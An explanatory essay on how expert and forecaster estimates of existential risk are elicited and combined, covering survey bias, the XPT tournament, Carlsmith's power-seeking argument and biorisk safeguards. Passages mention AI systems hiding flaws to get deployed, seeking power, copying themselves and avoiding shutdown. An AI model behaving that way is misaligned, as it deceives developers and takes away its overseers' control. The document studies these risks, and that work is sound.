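Even the AI Impacts survey, which invited everybody, got responses from only 15% of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked. If the other 85% think differently, the median could be badly wrong. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He also argues that merely asking researchers for a probability of extinction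 promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence.

One of AI Impacts' several replies is that 15% is a normal response rate. Surveys with over 20,000 invitations can expect about 10%, and a larger survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 got 4%. This comparison shows that the organisers were diligent, but the answers could still be biased, since those other surveys may have the same problem.

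The better replies concern what people knew when they decided whether to take part. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who started answering, 95% finished. Even if the 5% who dropped out were the least worried, and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question, the true median would be at the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where the estimate is still 5%.

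That leaves people like Dietterich, who never start. Based on a tiny informal poll, AI Impacts thinks that up to 10% of non-respondents might stay away because of their views, though it doubts the share is that high. Ten per cent would be roughly 1,570 people, or 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them would have answered zero and the other non-respondents would have answered like the people who took part, the true median would again fall at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, so it would still be 5%. It would fall to the recorded lower quartile, which was probably about 1%, only if a third of everyone invited had stayed away because they think the risk is nil.

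The opposite worry is that people who fear AI were more likely to take part. AI Impacts checked this by looking only at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5%, the same as for all respondents, although those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%.

One table in the survey's January 2024 preprint seems to show a much bigger gap, but it can't be right as printed. In it, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The median for those who had thought a lot would then have to be above 10%, but the next table gives a median of 5% for both groups.

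AI Impacts also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. The abstract of the journal version describes most groups as responding "at similar rates", which understates these differences. But uneven response rates bias the result only if the groups hold different views. Respondents in academia and industry had the same median of 5%. Those who took their first degree in Asia had a median of 10%, so the lower response rate in Asia may have lowered the overall figure slightly.

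This evidence makes it hard to attribute the 5% to a few enthusiasts, but it doesn't rule out a bias, because the second assumption in the calculation above is about how the majority who didn't respond would have answered, and nobody knows that. A better test would be to pay a random subset of the people invited several hundred dollars each, get most of them to answer, and compare their answers with the original ones. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50.

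### Rounds, discussion and revision

In a one-off survey, experts answer before hearing anyone else's reasons. Some will have misread the question, and others will lack a fact that a colleague knows. Structured procedures give them a chance to discover these problems and answer again, without letting the loudest or most senior person decide the result.

The oldest method is *Delphi*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. A facilitator sends out the questions, and each expert replies privately with a number and reasons. The facilitator then sends everyone the median, the range that contains the middle half of the answers, and a summary of the reasons without names. Experts whose answers fall outside the middle half usually have to explain them. Everyone answers again, and the process stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the answers stop changing. The result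 is normally the median of the last round.

Delphi's weakness is that people may drift towards the median simply because it is the median. The panel then looks more certain without having learned anything. An organiser can partly check for this by asking everyone who changes their estimate which argument persuaded them.

The *IDEA protocol* lets experts talk to each other but keeps their numerical estimates private. Suppose a panel wants to know how many laboratories worldwide will be able to build a pandemic virus from scratch in 2040.

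1. **Investigate.** The experts make sure that they understand the question, look at the evidence, and each give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. They also say how confident they are that the truth lies inside the range.
2. **Discuss.** The facilitator shows everyone's answers without names. The group compares evidence and clears up differences of meaning, such as whether a laboratory that must buy DNA from a supplier counts. It does not try to agree on a number.
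3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the second answers by calculation, commonly with a simple average.

The facilitator asks how confident experts are in their ranges because people mean different things by a plausible range. An expert who answers 80 to 500 laboratories, with a best guess of 200 and 60% confidence, is less certain than one who gives the same numbers with 80% confidence. To compare them, the facilitator widens the first range to 80% confidence by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60. The lower end becomes 200 − 120 × 80/60 = 40, and the upper end 200 + 300 × 80/60 = 600. For the probability of a single event, experts normally give only the lowest, highest and best figures, because it is unclear what 60% confidence in a range of probabilities would mean for something that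 happens once or not at all.

The *Sheffield elicitation framework*, developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, ends with the experts reaching agreement rather than with an average of their estimates. They meet in a workshop, usually after receiving a dossier of the evidence and practising giving probabilities. Each expert privately sets the lowest and highest plausible values, then names a median, which the true value is equally likely to fall above or below. They then divide each half in the same way to get the quartiles. The facilitator fits a probability curve to each person's answers and shows all the curves together.

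After discussing why their curves differ, the experts have to settle on a single one. The facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to the whole discussion, so they can keep their own views. An expert who still favours 500 laboratories can accept that such an observer would give some weight to the people who said 100. The facilitator fits a curve to the group's answer, tells the experts some of its consequences ("this gives a 5% chance of more than 900"), and adjusts it if they object.

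Both procedures suit quantities better than yes-or-no events. For existential catastrophe, they are probably most useful for the inputs to an estimate, such as how many groups could make a pathogen or how long a vaccine would take. They also take a lot of expert time. A questionnaire can reach thousands of people for a quarter of an hour each, whereas a Sheffield workshop may need half a dozen people for a day to estimate one or two quantities. A persuasive expert who is wrong can also mislead the whole group, which is harder to detect once there is only one curve.

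### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT combined several of these ideas on a bigger scale. From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters worked through questions about AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other threats. There were four stages:

1. Everyone forecast alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. People worked in teams with their own kind, so that experts talked to experts and superforecasters to superforecasters.
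3. The organisers mixed the two kinds in new teams, and members tried to persuade one another.
4. Teams saw arguments from outside their own team, and members could revise their forecasts a last time.

The organisers wanted to reward good forecasts with money, but nobody would be alive to collect a prize for predicting extinction, and forecasters would have to wait until 2100 to collect one for predicting survival. They therefore offered accuracy prizes on questions that would resolve within a few years. For the distant questions, they rewarded *intersubjective accuracy*, or how well a forecaster predicts other forecasters' answers. Someone who believed the risk was 10% but expected the superforecasters' median to be 1% could report both numbers, and would earn the reward if the median was near 1%.

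This rewards people for understanding the other side, which is useful in a tournament about persuasion, but not for being right about extinction. A forecaster could get a perfect score by knowing exactly what everyone else believed, even if everyone else was wrong.

After months of argument, the experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was still 6%, against the superforecasters' 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The specialists' medians were 3% for extinction caused by AI and 12% for a catastrophe caused by AI, while the superforecasters' were 0.38% and 2.13%. Both groups' medians imply that roughly a fifth or a quarter of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, so the disagreement over AI, unlike the one over all causes together, seems to have been mostly about whether a catastrophe would happen.

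The standing panel of 2026 used the same definition of catastrophe, so its answers can be compared with the 12% given by the XPT's AI specialists. The panel's experts gave slightly lower estimates even if progress to 2030 is rapid: 10% by 2100, compared with 2% if progress is slow. The difference in recruitment may matter. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, and concern about existential risk is common in that movement. The gap between the two groups' estimates in the tournament therefore partly reflects differences in community as well as skill.

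Few people changed their estimates much, though the organisers had hoped they would. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, later suggested some reasons. He thought that participants spread their efforts at persuasion too thinly over 59 questions, when they should have concentrated on a few that divided them, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. The organisers had asked each person to attend to at least 15. McCluskey also didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning among the experts he dealt with. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was the same sort of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

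If McCluskey is right, many people never properly heard the other side, so the tournament is weaker evidence than it seems that the disagreement is stubborn. The timing can't have helped, since the XPT finished a month before the release of ChatGPT, when "it's hype" was an easier position to hold. Alternatively, participants may have understood the arguments and weighed them differently, in which case more discussion would achieve little. The institute later ran a smaller follow-up study, on AI alone, to find out which explanation was right.

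### When the format changes the answer

Alongside the tournament, Karger and colleagues asked college-educated members of the public about extinction, using two versions of the questions. According to AI Impacts, one version showed people the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". This version produced estimates of extinction from AI nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the ordinary question did. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

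The two groups probably didn't hold such different views. Most people in them likely had no number in mind and built one from whatever the question supplied. People asked for a percentage think of numbers between 0 and 100, so 1% feels like the bottom of the scale. Someone who has just read about lightning can use it as a comparison, and may feel that extinction by AI must be rarer still.

The experiment changed both the examples and the format, so it doesn't show which one changed people's answers. Four randomly chosen groups would separate the two effects: percentages with and without the examples, and "1 in X" with and without the examples. The experiment also doesn't show which version is closer to what people believe. The known yearly rate at which lightning kills individuals gives no information about AI, so the lower answers may be no more thoughtful than the higher ones.

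Critics have used the result to argue that the AI authors' 5% really means a minuscule probability. AI Impacts replies that a person who believes in 0.0001% and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many of its respondents gave 10% or more, and it seems unlikely that they also meant tiny numbers. If the effect were this strong, people who had thought about the subject, and had come across other rare dangers while doing so, would also be expected to give much lower figures. In the survey, their figures were similar or higher.

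These are reasonable points, but nobody has run the same experiment on AI researchers, and the format of a question does affect their answers. AI Impacts asked half of them in what year machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task. It gave the other half fixed dates and asked for the probability at each one. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. This twofold difference is much smaller than a millionfold one, but it is large enough to matter to anyone who quotes the forecast without the question.

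### A vote share reported as a probability

The other well-documented failure came from the standing panel, where a question's wording misled the people reporting the result. In 2025 the organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. It would be hard to judge objectively whether such a world had arrived, so the organisers planned to have the panel vote in December 2030. They asked members what percentage of panellists would then choose each scenario as the closest match to reality.

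On average, experts expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. The first report presented the 23% as the *chance* of rapid progress. Readers objected on two grounds. First, the closest match out of three descriptions may still be a poor match, so even a unanimous vote for "rapid" would not mean that AI could do everything on the list. Second, an expected share of the vote is not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

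Two panellists could have answered 23% for different reasons. One might be sure that the situation in 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid, which leaves no chance of a majority for "rapid". The other might see a 23% chance that progress is so dramatic that everyone votes "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. The vote share is also the panellist's probability of rapid progress only in the second case.

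The institute accepted the criticism and corrected the report in November 2025. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The difference between a share of votes and a probability became more important in 2026, when the panel forecast the risk of catastrophe in a slow world and in a rapid one. Combining those forecasts into an overall risk requires the probability of each world. The 23% and 28% are predictions about a vote, not about AI, so multiplying the 10% risk in the rapid world by 23% would not give that world's contribution to the overall risk. To get a usable weight, the organisers would have to ask each panellist for the probability that most of the panel will choose "rapid", and for the risk of catastrophe if it does.

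## Breaking the estimate into conditional probabilities

A panellist's probability for each world and risk of catastrophe within each are enough to calculate an overall estimate. Suppose a panellist gives 20% to rapid progress, 50% to moderate and 30% to slow, with catastrophe risks of 10%, 5% and 2%. Multiplying each world's probability by its risk and adding the results gives 2% + 2.5% + 0.6% = 5.1%.

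The multiplication relies on the *chain rule*. The probability that several events all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The rule is exact, however strongly the events influence each other. The estimate can still be wrong if the figures are poor or the chain leaves out another way to reach the same outcome.

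### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied the rule to one way that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The systems he worries about outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and make plans that account for what gaining power would let them do. Each figure in the table is conditional on all the earlier steps being true.

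| Step | Probability | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
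| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was least sure how to think about step 3. A flawed system might hide its flaws to get deployed, but that is a fairly specific behaviour and developers will be looking for it. At step 5 he notes that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less severe than humans losing control. When he used low and high figures for every step, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, though the paper keeps the old figures for the steps.

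Carlsmith's employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked other people to estimate the probabilities of the same steps. Twelve of their reviews are public in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021). Their overall estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%. Open Philanthropy also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to ask superforecasters for the same probabilities, and their medians are in the last row.

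| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

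Wallace and the engineer both arrive at 2%, but they disagree about nearly every step. Wallace doubts that such systems will be possible by 2070, and doubts that safe ones would be much harder to build than dangerous ones, but thinks serious damage is almost certain if the first three steps come true. The engineer thinks both claims are likely, but that people will probably prevent the damage. If they both became certain of step 1 and changed nothing else, Wallace's estimate would rise to 17% and the engineer's only to 2.5%.

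The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps and far more optimistic about the rest. Their 40% at step 6 partly reflects their ethical views, since that step concerns how bad a future run by AI systems would be. Carlsmith writes in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that this made him less inclined to defer to them. He moved a little towards their estimate.

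### Do long chains make the answer too small?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thinks that arguments like Carlsmith's tend to produce numbers that are too low. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for an overall chance of about 2%. After Trump had passed four, the same figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%. A candidate who survives four stages is probably stronger than anyone had thought, so the later stages should have had higher probabilities from the start. An Alignment Forum entry, *multiple stage fallacy*, says that Silver's low initial forecast may still have been reasonable and that the likelier mistake was giving the last two stages 50% each.

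Treating related failures as independent can make an estimate much too low. Suppose a disaster needs four failures, and the world is equally likely to be careless or careful. Each failure has a 90% chance in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Taken alone, every failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying four of those gives 6%. But the first failure is strong evidence that the world is careless, which makes the later failures more likely. The chances of each failure given the earlier ones are 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%, which multiply to 33%.

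Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and two others. People may avoid giving very high probabilities, so every extra step lowers the answer. Someone who never goes above 90% can't get above 53% with six steps, even if all six are nearly certain. And the catastrophe might happen even if some of the steps don't. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith therefore treats his 5% as a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

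He replies that the alternatives have problems too. A short argument, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many things have to go wrong. People may also make the opposite mistake. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses the claim that people fail to multiply along a chain of independent events. If ten locks each have a 90% chance of opening, all ten will open only about 35% of the time, which is lower than many people would guess.

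As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. Nate Soares, one of the reviewers, also used three steps in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, but gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall. So the number of steps explains little of the gap between their two estimates. Soares thinks a gap this large must reflect real disagreement about AI, though he suspects the fallacy has made even his 77% too low.

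Individual answers give some evidence of the bias, but not much. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, well below his overall 65%. Among the superforecasters, the median overall answer was 1%, while the medians for the steps multiply to only 0.2%, though part of that gap comes from taking medians before multiplying. Most of the 21 who first answered alone gave an overall figure equal to the product of their own steps, so those figures can't serve as an independent check. Two gave overall figures far above their products, one 15% against 0.4% and the other 5% against 0.007%. They may have counted other routes to catastrophe, or may not have believed their own figures for the steps.

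Soares and another reviewer, Eli Lifland, also object to the direction of the chain. In Carlsmith's version, humanity is safe if any one step fails. They think it may be more natural to ask what has to go right. If survival needs six successes, and a cautious forecaster gives each of them at most 90%, the risk is at least 47%. Carlsmith did write a "positive" version of his argument, but it only replaces each probability with its complement (for example, 65% becomes 35%), so it doesn't test whether the direction affects the estimate. A better test would be to write a separate list of what survival requires, use it to estimate the chance of survival on another day, and see whether that figure and the original risk estimate add up to 100%.

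### Adding up separate causes

A figure for all existential risk also has to include engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. These are alternatives to each other, and humanity has to survive every one. If they are independent, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the total is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … = 1 − ∏(1 − p)

Three independent risks of 10% therefore combine to 27.1%. Adding them gives 30%, which is too high because it counts a world once for each disaster that would have struck it.

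Independence is a strong assumption, because incompetent governments would make several disasters more likely at once. If the three disasters always occurred together, the total risk would be 10%, and if they never did, it would be 30%. However the risks are related, the total can't be lower than the largest single risk or higher than their sum.

One disaster can also cause another. Simon Beard, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives an example in a comment on *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*. He doubts that a pandemic would kill everyone directly, but it might cause a nuclear-armed state to collapse and leave its weapons unsecured. Pandemic specialists and nuclear specialists could both include that scenario in their estimates, or each could leave it to the other.

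*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* argues that a long list of causes can inflate the total, just as a long chain can shrink it. Ten independent causes at 1% each give a total of 9.6%. If the right figure for each was 0.1%, but the forecaster wrote 1% because it felt like the smallest reasonable answer, that total is nearly ten times too high.

The formula also works backwards. The XPT's experts gave a median 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes, and its biosecurity experts gave 1% for extinction from engineered pathogens. Clancy used these to find the risk from everything else:

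1 − (1 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.01) = 5.05%, or about 5.1%

Subtraction gives 5%, so the method hardly matters here, but it matters more for larger risks. Clancy subtracts Ord's estimate for AI (1 in 10) from Ord's total (1 in 6), which leaves 1 in 15, or 6.7%, for other causes. The formula gives 7.4%. Subtraction is correct if Ord's 1 in 10 is the chance that AI causes the catastrophe, while the formula is correct if the risks are independent and 1 in 10 is the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe if nothing else did first.

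### When one event prevents another

If humanity goes extinct from one cause, a later pandemic cannot kill anyone. Events that can prevent each other in this way are *competing events*, and they make forecasts look lower than the underlying danger. Someone might give a low chance of an engineered pandemic by 2100 because they think pathogens are hard to make, or because they expect AI to transform the world first.

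Clancy wanted the risk in a world that goes on much as it does now, so he had to remove the second reason. For the experts, he added the 5.1% chance of extinction from other causes to a 25% chance that AI transforms the economy. His stand-in for that transformation was the XPT's question about whether world output will grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. The sum is 30.1%. Spread evenly over 77 years, it means a 0.46% chance each year of leaving the present kind of world, and about a 70.1% chance of still being in it in 2100. Clancy then divided the experts' forecast of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity by that figure:

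10.25% / 70.1% = 14.62%

The superforecasters gave only a 3.65% chance of leaving the present kind of world, so their 4% barely rises, to 4.16%.

The calculation assumes that extinction and transformation are mutually exclusive and that the chance of either is constant from year to year. It counts a single year of 15% growth as a transformation, which may be too generous. It also combines AI specialists' answers about growth with biosecurity specialists' answers about pandemics. Clancy thinks this matters less than it might, since experts' views on catastrophic risks were strongly correlated across fields.

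The assumption that changes the answer most is that no pandemic happens in any world that leaves the present regime by 2100. A pandemic in 2040 followed by a transformation in 2070 breaks it, because the pandemic had already happened. Suppose instead that pandemics arrive at a constant yearly rate λ and that the world leaves the present regime at a rate μ. The chance of a pandemic within T years, before any such exit, is

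λ / (λ + μ) × (1 − e^(−(λ + μ)T))

Setting this to 10.25%, with μ at 0.46% and T at 77 years, gives a λ of about 0.17%. Without any exits, that rate would produce a 12.1% chance by 2100. Clancy's 14.62% is therefore probably too high given his own picture of the future, though he deliberately chose assumptions that made the danger look larger.

The adjusted figure is useful for studying pandemics in an otherwise normal century, but it doesn't belong in a total for existential risk, because the competing events might happen.

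### From a mass catastrophe to extinction

Another way to split the estimate is to ask how likely a huge disaster is, and then how likely such a disaster is to cause human extinction. The XPT medians gave a rough estimate of the second probability. Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, built a more detailed one from Metaculus's Ragnarok Series, a set of questions about disasters this century.

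The forecasters estimated the chance that more than 10% of humanity dies, the cause if that happens, and the chance that such a disaster goes on to kill more than 95%. To get from 95% dead to extinction, Grilo used guesses by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez. She thought extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, if infrastructure and climate are intact. Grilo also had to guess how often each kind of disaster would damage them.

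| Cause | Over 10% die | Over 95% die, given over 10% | Extinction, given over 95% | Extinction in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 9.6% | 75% | 39% | 2.84% |
| Nuclear war | 9.6% | 4% | 43% | 0.30% |
| Engineered pathogens | 9.6% | 9% | 25% | 0.22% |

The forecasters thought all three causes were equally likely to kill a tenth of humanity. They rated AI about ten times as dangerous as the others only because they expected three-quarters of AI catastrophes to kill nearly everyone. The ranking therefore depends on the estimates in the middle column.

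The nuclear total is less reliable than it looks because it depends on an assumption about wars that kill less than 95% of humanity. Multiplying its three figures gives only 0.17%, and the rest comes from these smaller wars. Grilo assumed that the chance of extinction rises in a straight line from zero as the death toll grows, so even a war that kills 5% of humanity carries a little extinction risk. This assumption has a large effect because smaller wars are much more likely.

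Combining all the causes as if they were independent gives a 4.26% chance of extinction. Metaculus's questions about disasters from any cause give only 1.77%, which is less than the figure for AI alone. Grilo points out this contradiction, which a better formula for combining causes wouldn't fix.

### Early events that would change people's minds

Most of these estimates concern events decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for earlier events that would show which branch of a probability tree the world is on. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and asked which events would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, given the events before it in the tree. The interviews produced 75 questions.

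Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event, and the risk of extinction if it did or didn't happen. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the two risks must average to the person's present estimate. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and gives an event a 20% chance. If the event would lower their estimate to 6.2%, its absence must raise it to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. Asking about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen is therefore not very informative, since its absence would barely change the estimate.

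The researchers scored each question on how much its answer should shift a forecaster's belief, where 100% means the answer would be as informative as knowing whether extinction happens. The best question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and governments failing to respond effectively, scored 6.3%. One about AI systems depriving many people of rights by 2030, for example by freezing their assets or stopping them from voting, scored 3.6%. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting sites scored 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, but this difference comes from eight people's quick guesses about very small probabilities.

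The institute used the same idea to find out why the XPT's participants had failed to persuade each other. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts concerned about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the participants spent eight weeks reading, talking and looking for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

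The concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this change came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI after GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so McCluskey's explanation for the XPT, that people had never properly engaged with the other side, probably doesn't apply here.

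One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would move them. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years passed without one. But by the participants' own figures, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This is an average over both possible answers, so the less expected one could have a bigger effect.

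The chain rule helps show where the two groups disagree. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, discusses an argument with two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that if it does, it will destroy humanity. The groups nearly agreed on a claim close to the first premise, with the sceptics giving a 90% chance and the concerned group 88% that by 2100 AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important fields. If a catastrophe requires AI like that, dividing each group's median risk of catastrophe by its median chance of such AI gives a conditional risk of about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. More evidence that AI is becoming capable would do little to close that gap.

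Some of the gap comes from the groups' different timelines. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years. But that question also counted the death of half of humanity and a severe fall in well-being, so Rosenberg and colleagues changed the definition of the outcome as well as the deadline. Asking about existential catastrophe alone over a thousand years would show how much of the agreement comes from the longer period.

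## Asking experts how far research and safeguards lower the risk

Splitting an estimate into steps shows where someone could stop a catastrophe, but not what would stop it. An expert who gives an engineered pathogen a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe may be counting on new vaccines, quarantine or luck to prevent one. To find out how far research or a safeguard lowers the risk, an organiser has to ask experts directly. The wording of the question matters because people use "averting" to mean three different things.

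### Three meanings of averting

The chance that science averts a catastrophe can mean the chance that people cope with the hazard, given the efforts everyone expects them to make. This is one minus the conditional probability of catastrophe. It can also mean the chance that a particular programme prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, or the chance that the problem has a solution at all, whether or not anyone finds it in time.

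| What the organiser wants to know | A question that asks it | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Will expected efforts avert the catastrophe? | "If someone releases an engineered pandemic pathogen before 2100, what is the probability that it kills less than 10% of humanity, given the research and safeguards you expect?" | One |
| How much does a named programme help? | "What is the probability that an engineered pathogen kills 10% of humanity by 2100 if governments fund this vaccine programme from 2027? What is it if they don't, and nothing else differs at the start?" | Two |
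| Is the problem solvable? | "If the world had 200 years to look for a defence against such pathogens, what is the probability that it would find one that works?" | One |

One person's answers can differ widely. Someone might be 95% sure that a defence is possible but give only a 60% chance that people will have it and use it in time. They might also think that the vaccine programme would raise that chance only to 61%, because other laboratories would do most of the same work anyway. A problem can also be insoluble without ending in catastrophe, if nobody ever creates the hazard.

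Panellists need to forecast the risk both with and without the programme, because its effect is the difference between the two and only one of those situations will happen. A panellist who estimates only a 3% risk with the programme hasn't said how much the programme changes the risk.

### Absolute and relative reductions

Write p₀ for the risk without the programme and p₁ for the risk with it. Then

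absolute reduction = p₀ − p₁

relative reduction = 1 − p₁ / p₀

The ratio p₁ / p₀ is the *relative risk*, so a relative risk of 0.75 is a relative reduction of 25%. Suppose three panellists judge the same programme.

| | Risk without it | Risk with it | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panellist A | 20% | 19% | 1 point | 5% |
| Panellist B | 2% | 1% | 1 point | 50% |
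| Panellist C | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 50% |

A calculation of expected lives saved, like Gowers's, uses the absolute reduction in risk, so A and B should value the programme equally. But B thinks the programme removes half of a small risk, while A thinks it removes only a twentieth of a large one. If they agreed that the risk without the programme is 2%, and kept their relative figures, B would still expect a cut of 1 percentage point, but A would expect a cut of only 0.1.

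The absolute reduction is also the chance that a catastrophe happens only if the programme does not go ahead, minus the chance that it happens only if the programme does. The interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked participants to imagine a world where AI would have caused a catastrophe without the safety community's efforts. It helps experts to describe how the efforts succeed in such a world before they give a number. The second chance matters too, because a vaccine programme, for example, might publish a method that helps an attacker.

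Organisers often save a question by using people's ordinary, all-things-considered forecast in place of p₀. That makes the programme look weaker than the respondents believe it is, because the ordinary forecast already includes some chance that the programme goes ahead. If that chance is q, and adoption isn't a sign of anything else about the world,

ordinary forecast = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

If a respondent puts the risk at 4% without the safeguards (p₀) and 2% with them (p₁), and gives them an even chance of being adopted, their ordinary forecast is 3%. Comparing that forecast with p₁ gives a reduction of one percentage point, although the respondent believes the safeguards would lower the risk by two.

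### Safeguards against AI-enabled epidemics

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 strong general forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They then estimated it again assuming AI had gained one of thirteen capabilities and, for some of these, once more with safeguards in place. The experts' medians included the following.

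| What the experts assumed | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same influenza capability, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The package of safeguards would require developers of the most advanced models to keep them proprietary, so that nobody could download one and remove its restrictions, and to defend them against *jailbreaking*, which means writing prompts that get around those restrictions. Major economies would also make companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders.

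The package lowers the risk by 0.85 percentage points, or 68%. That reduction equals 89% of the 0.95 points that the AI capability adds, which is why the institute could say that the safeguards come close to cancelling the increase. But the safeguards remove 89% of AI's contribution only if they don't also reduce the risk that existed before the capability, and screening DNA orders would also stop an attacker who had learned everything from textbooks. If the safeguards reduced that existing risk from 0.3% to 0.2%, the AI capability would still add 0.2 points with them in place, so the package would have removed 79% of AI's contribution. Separating the two effects requires a fourth forecast, for a world with the safeguards but without the capability.

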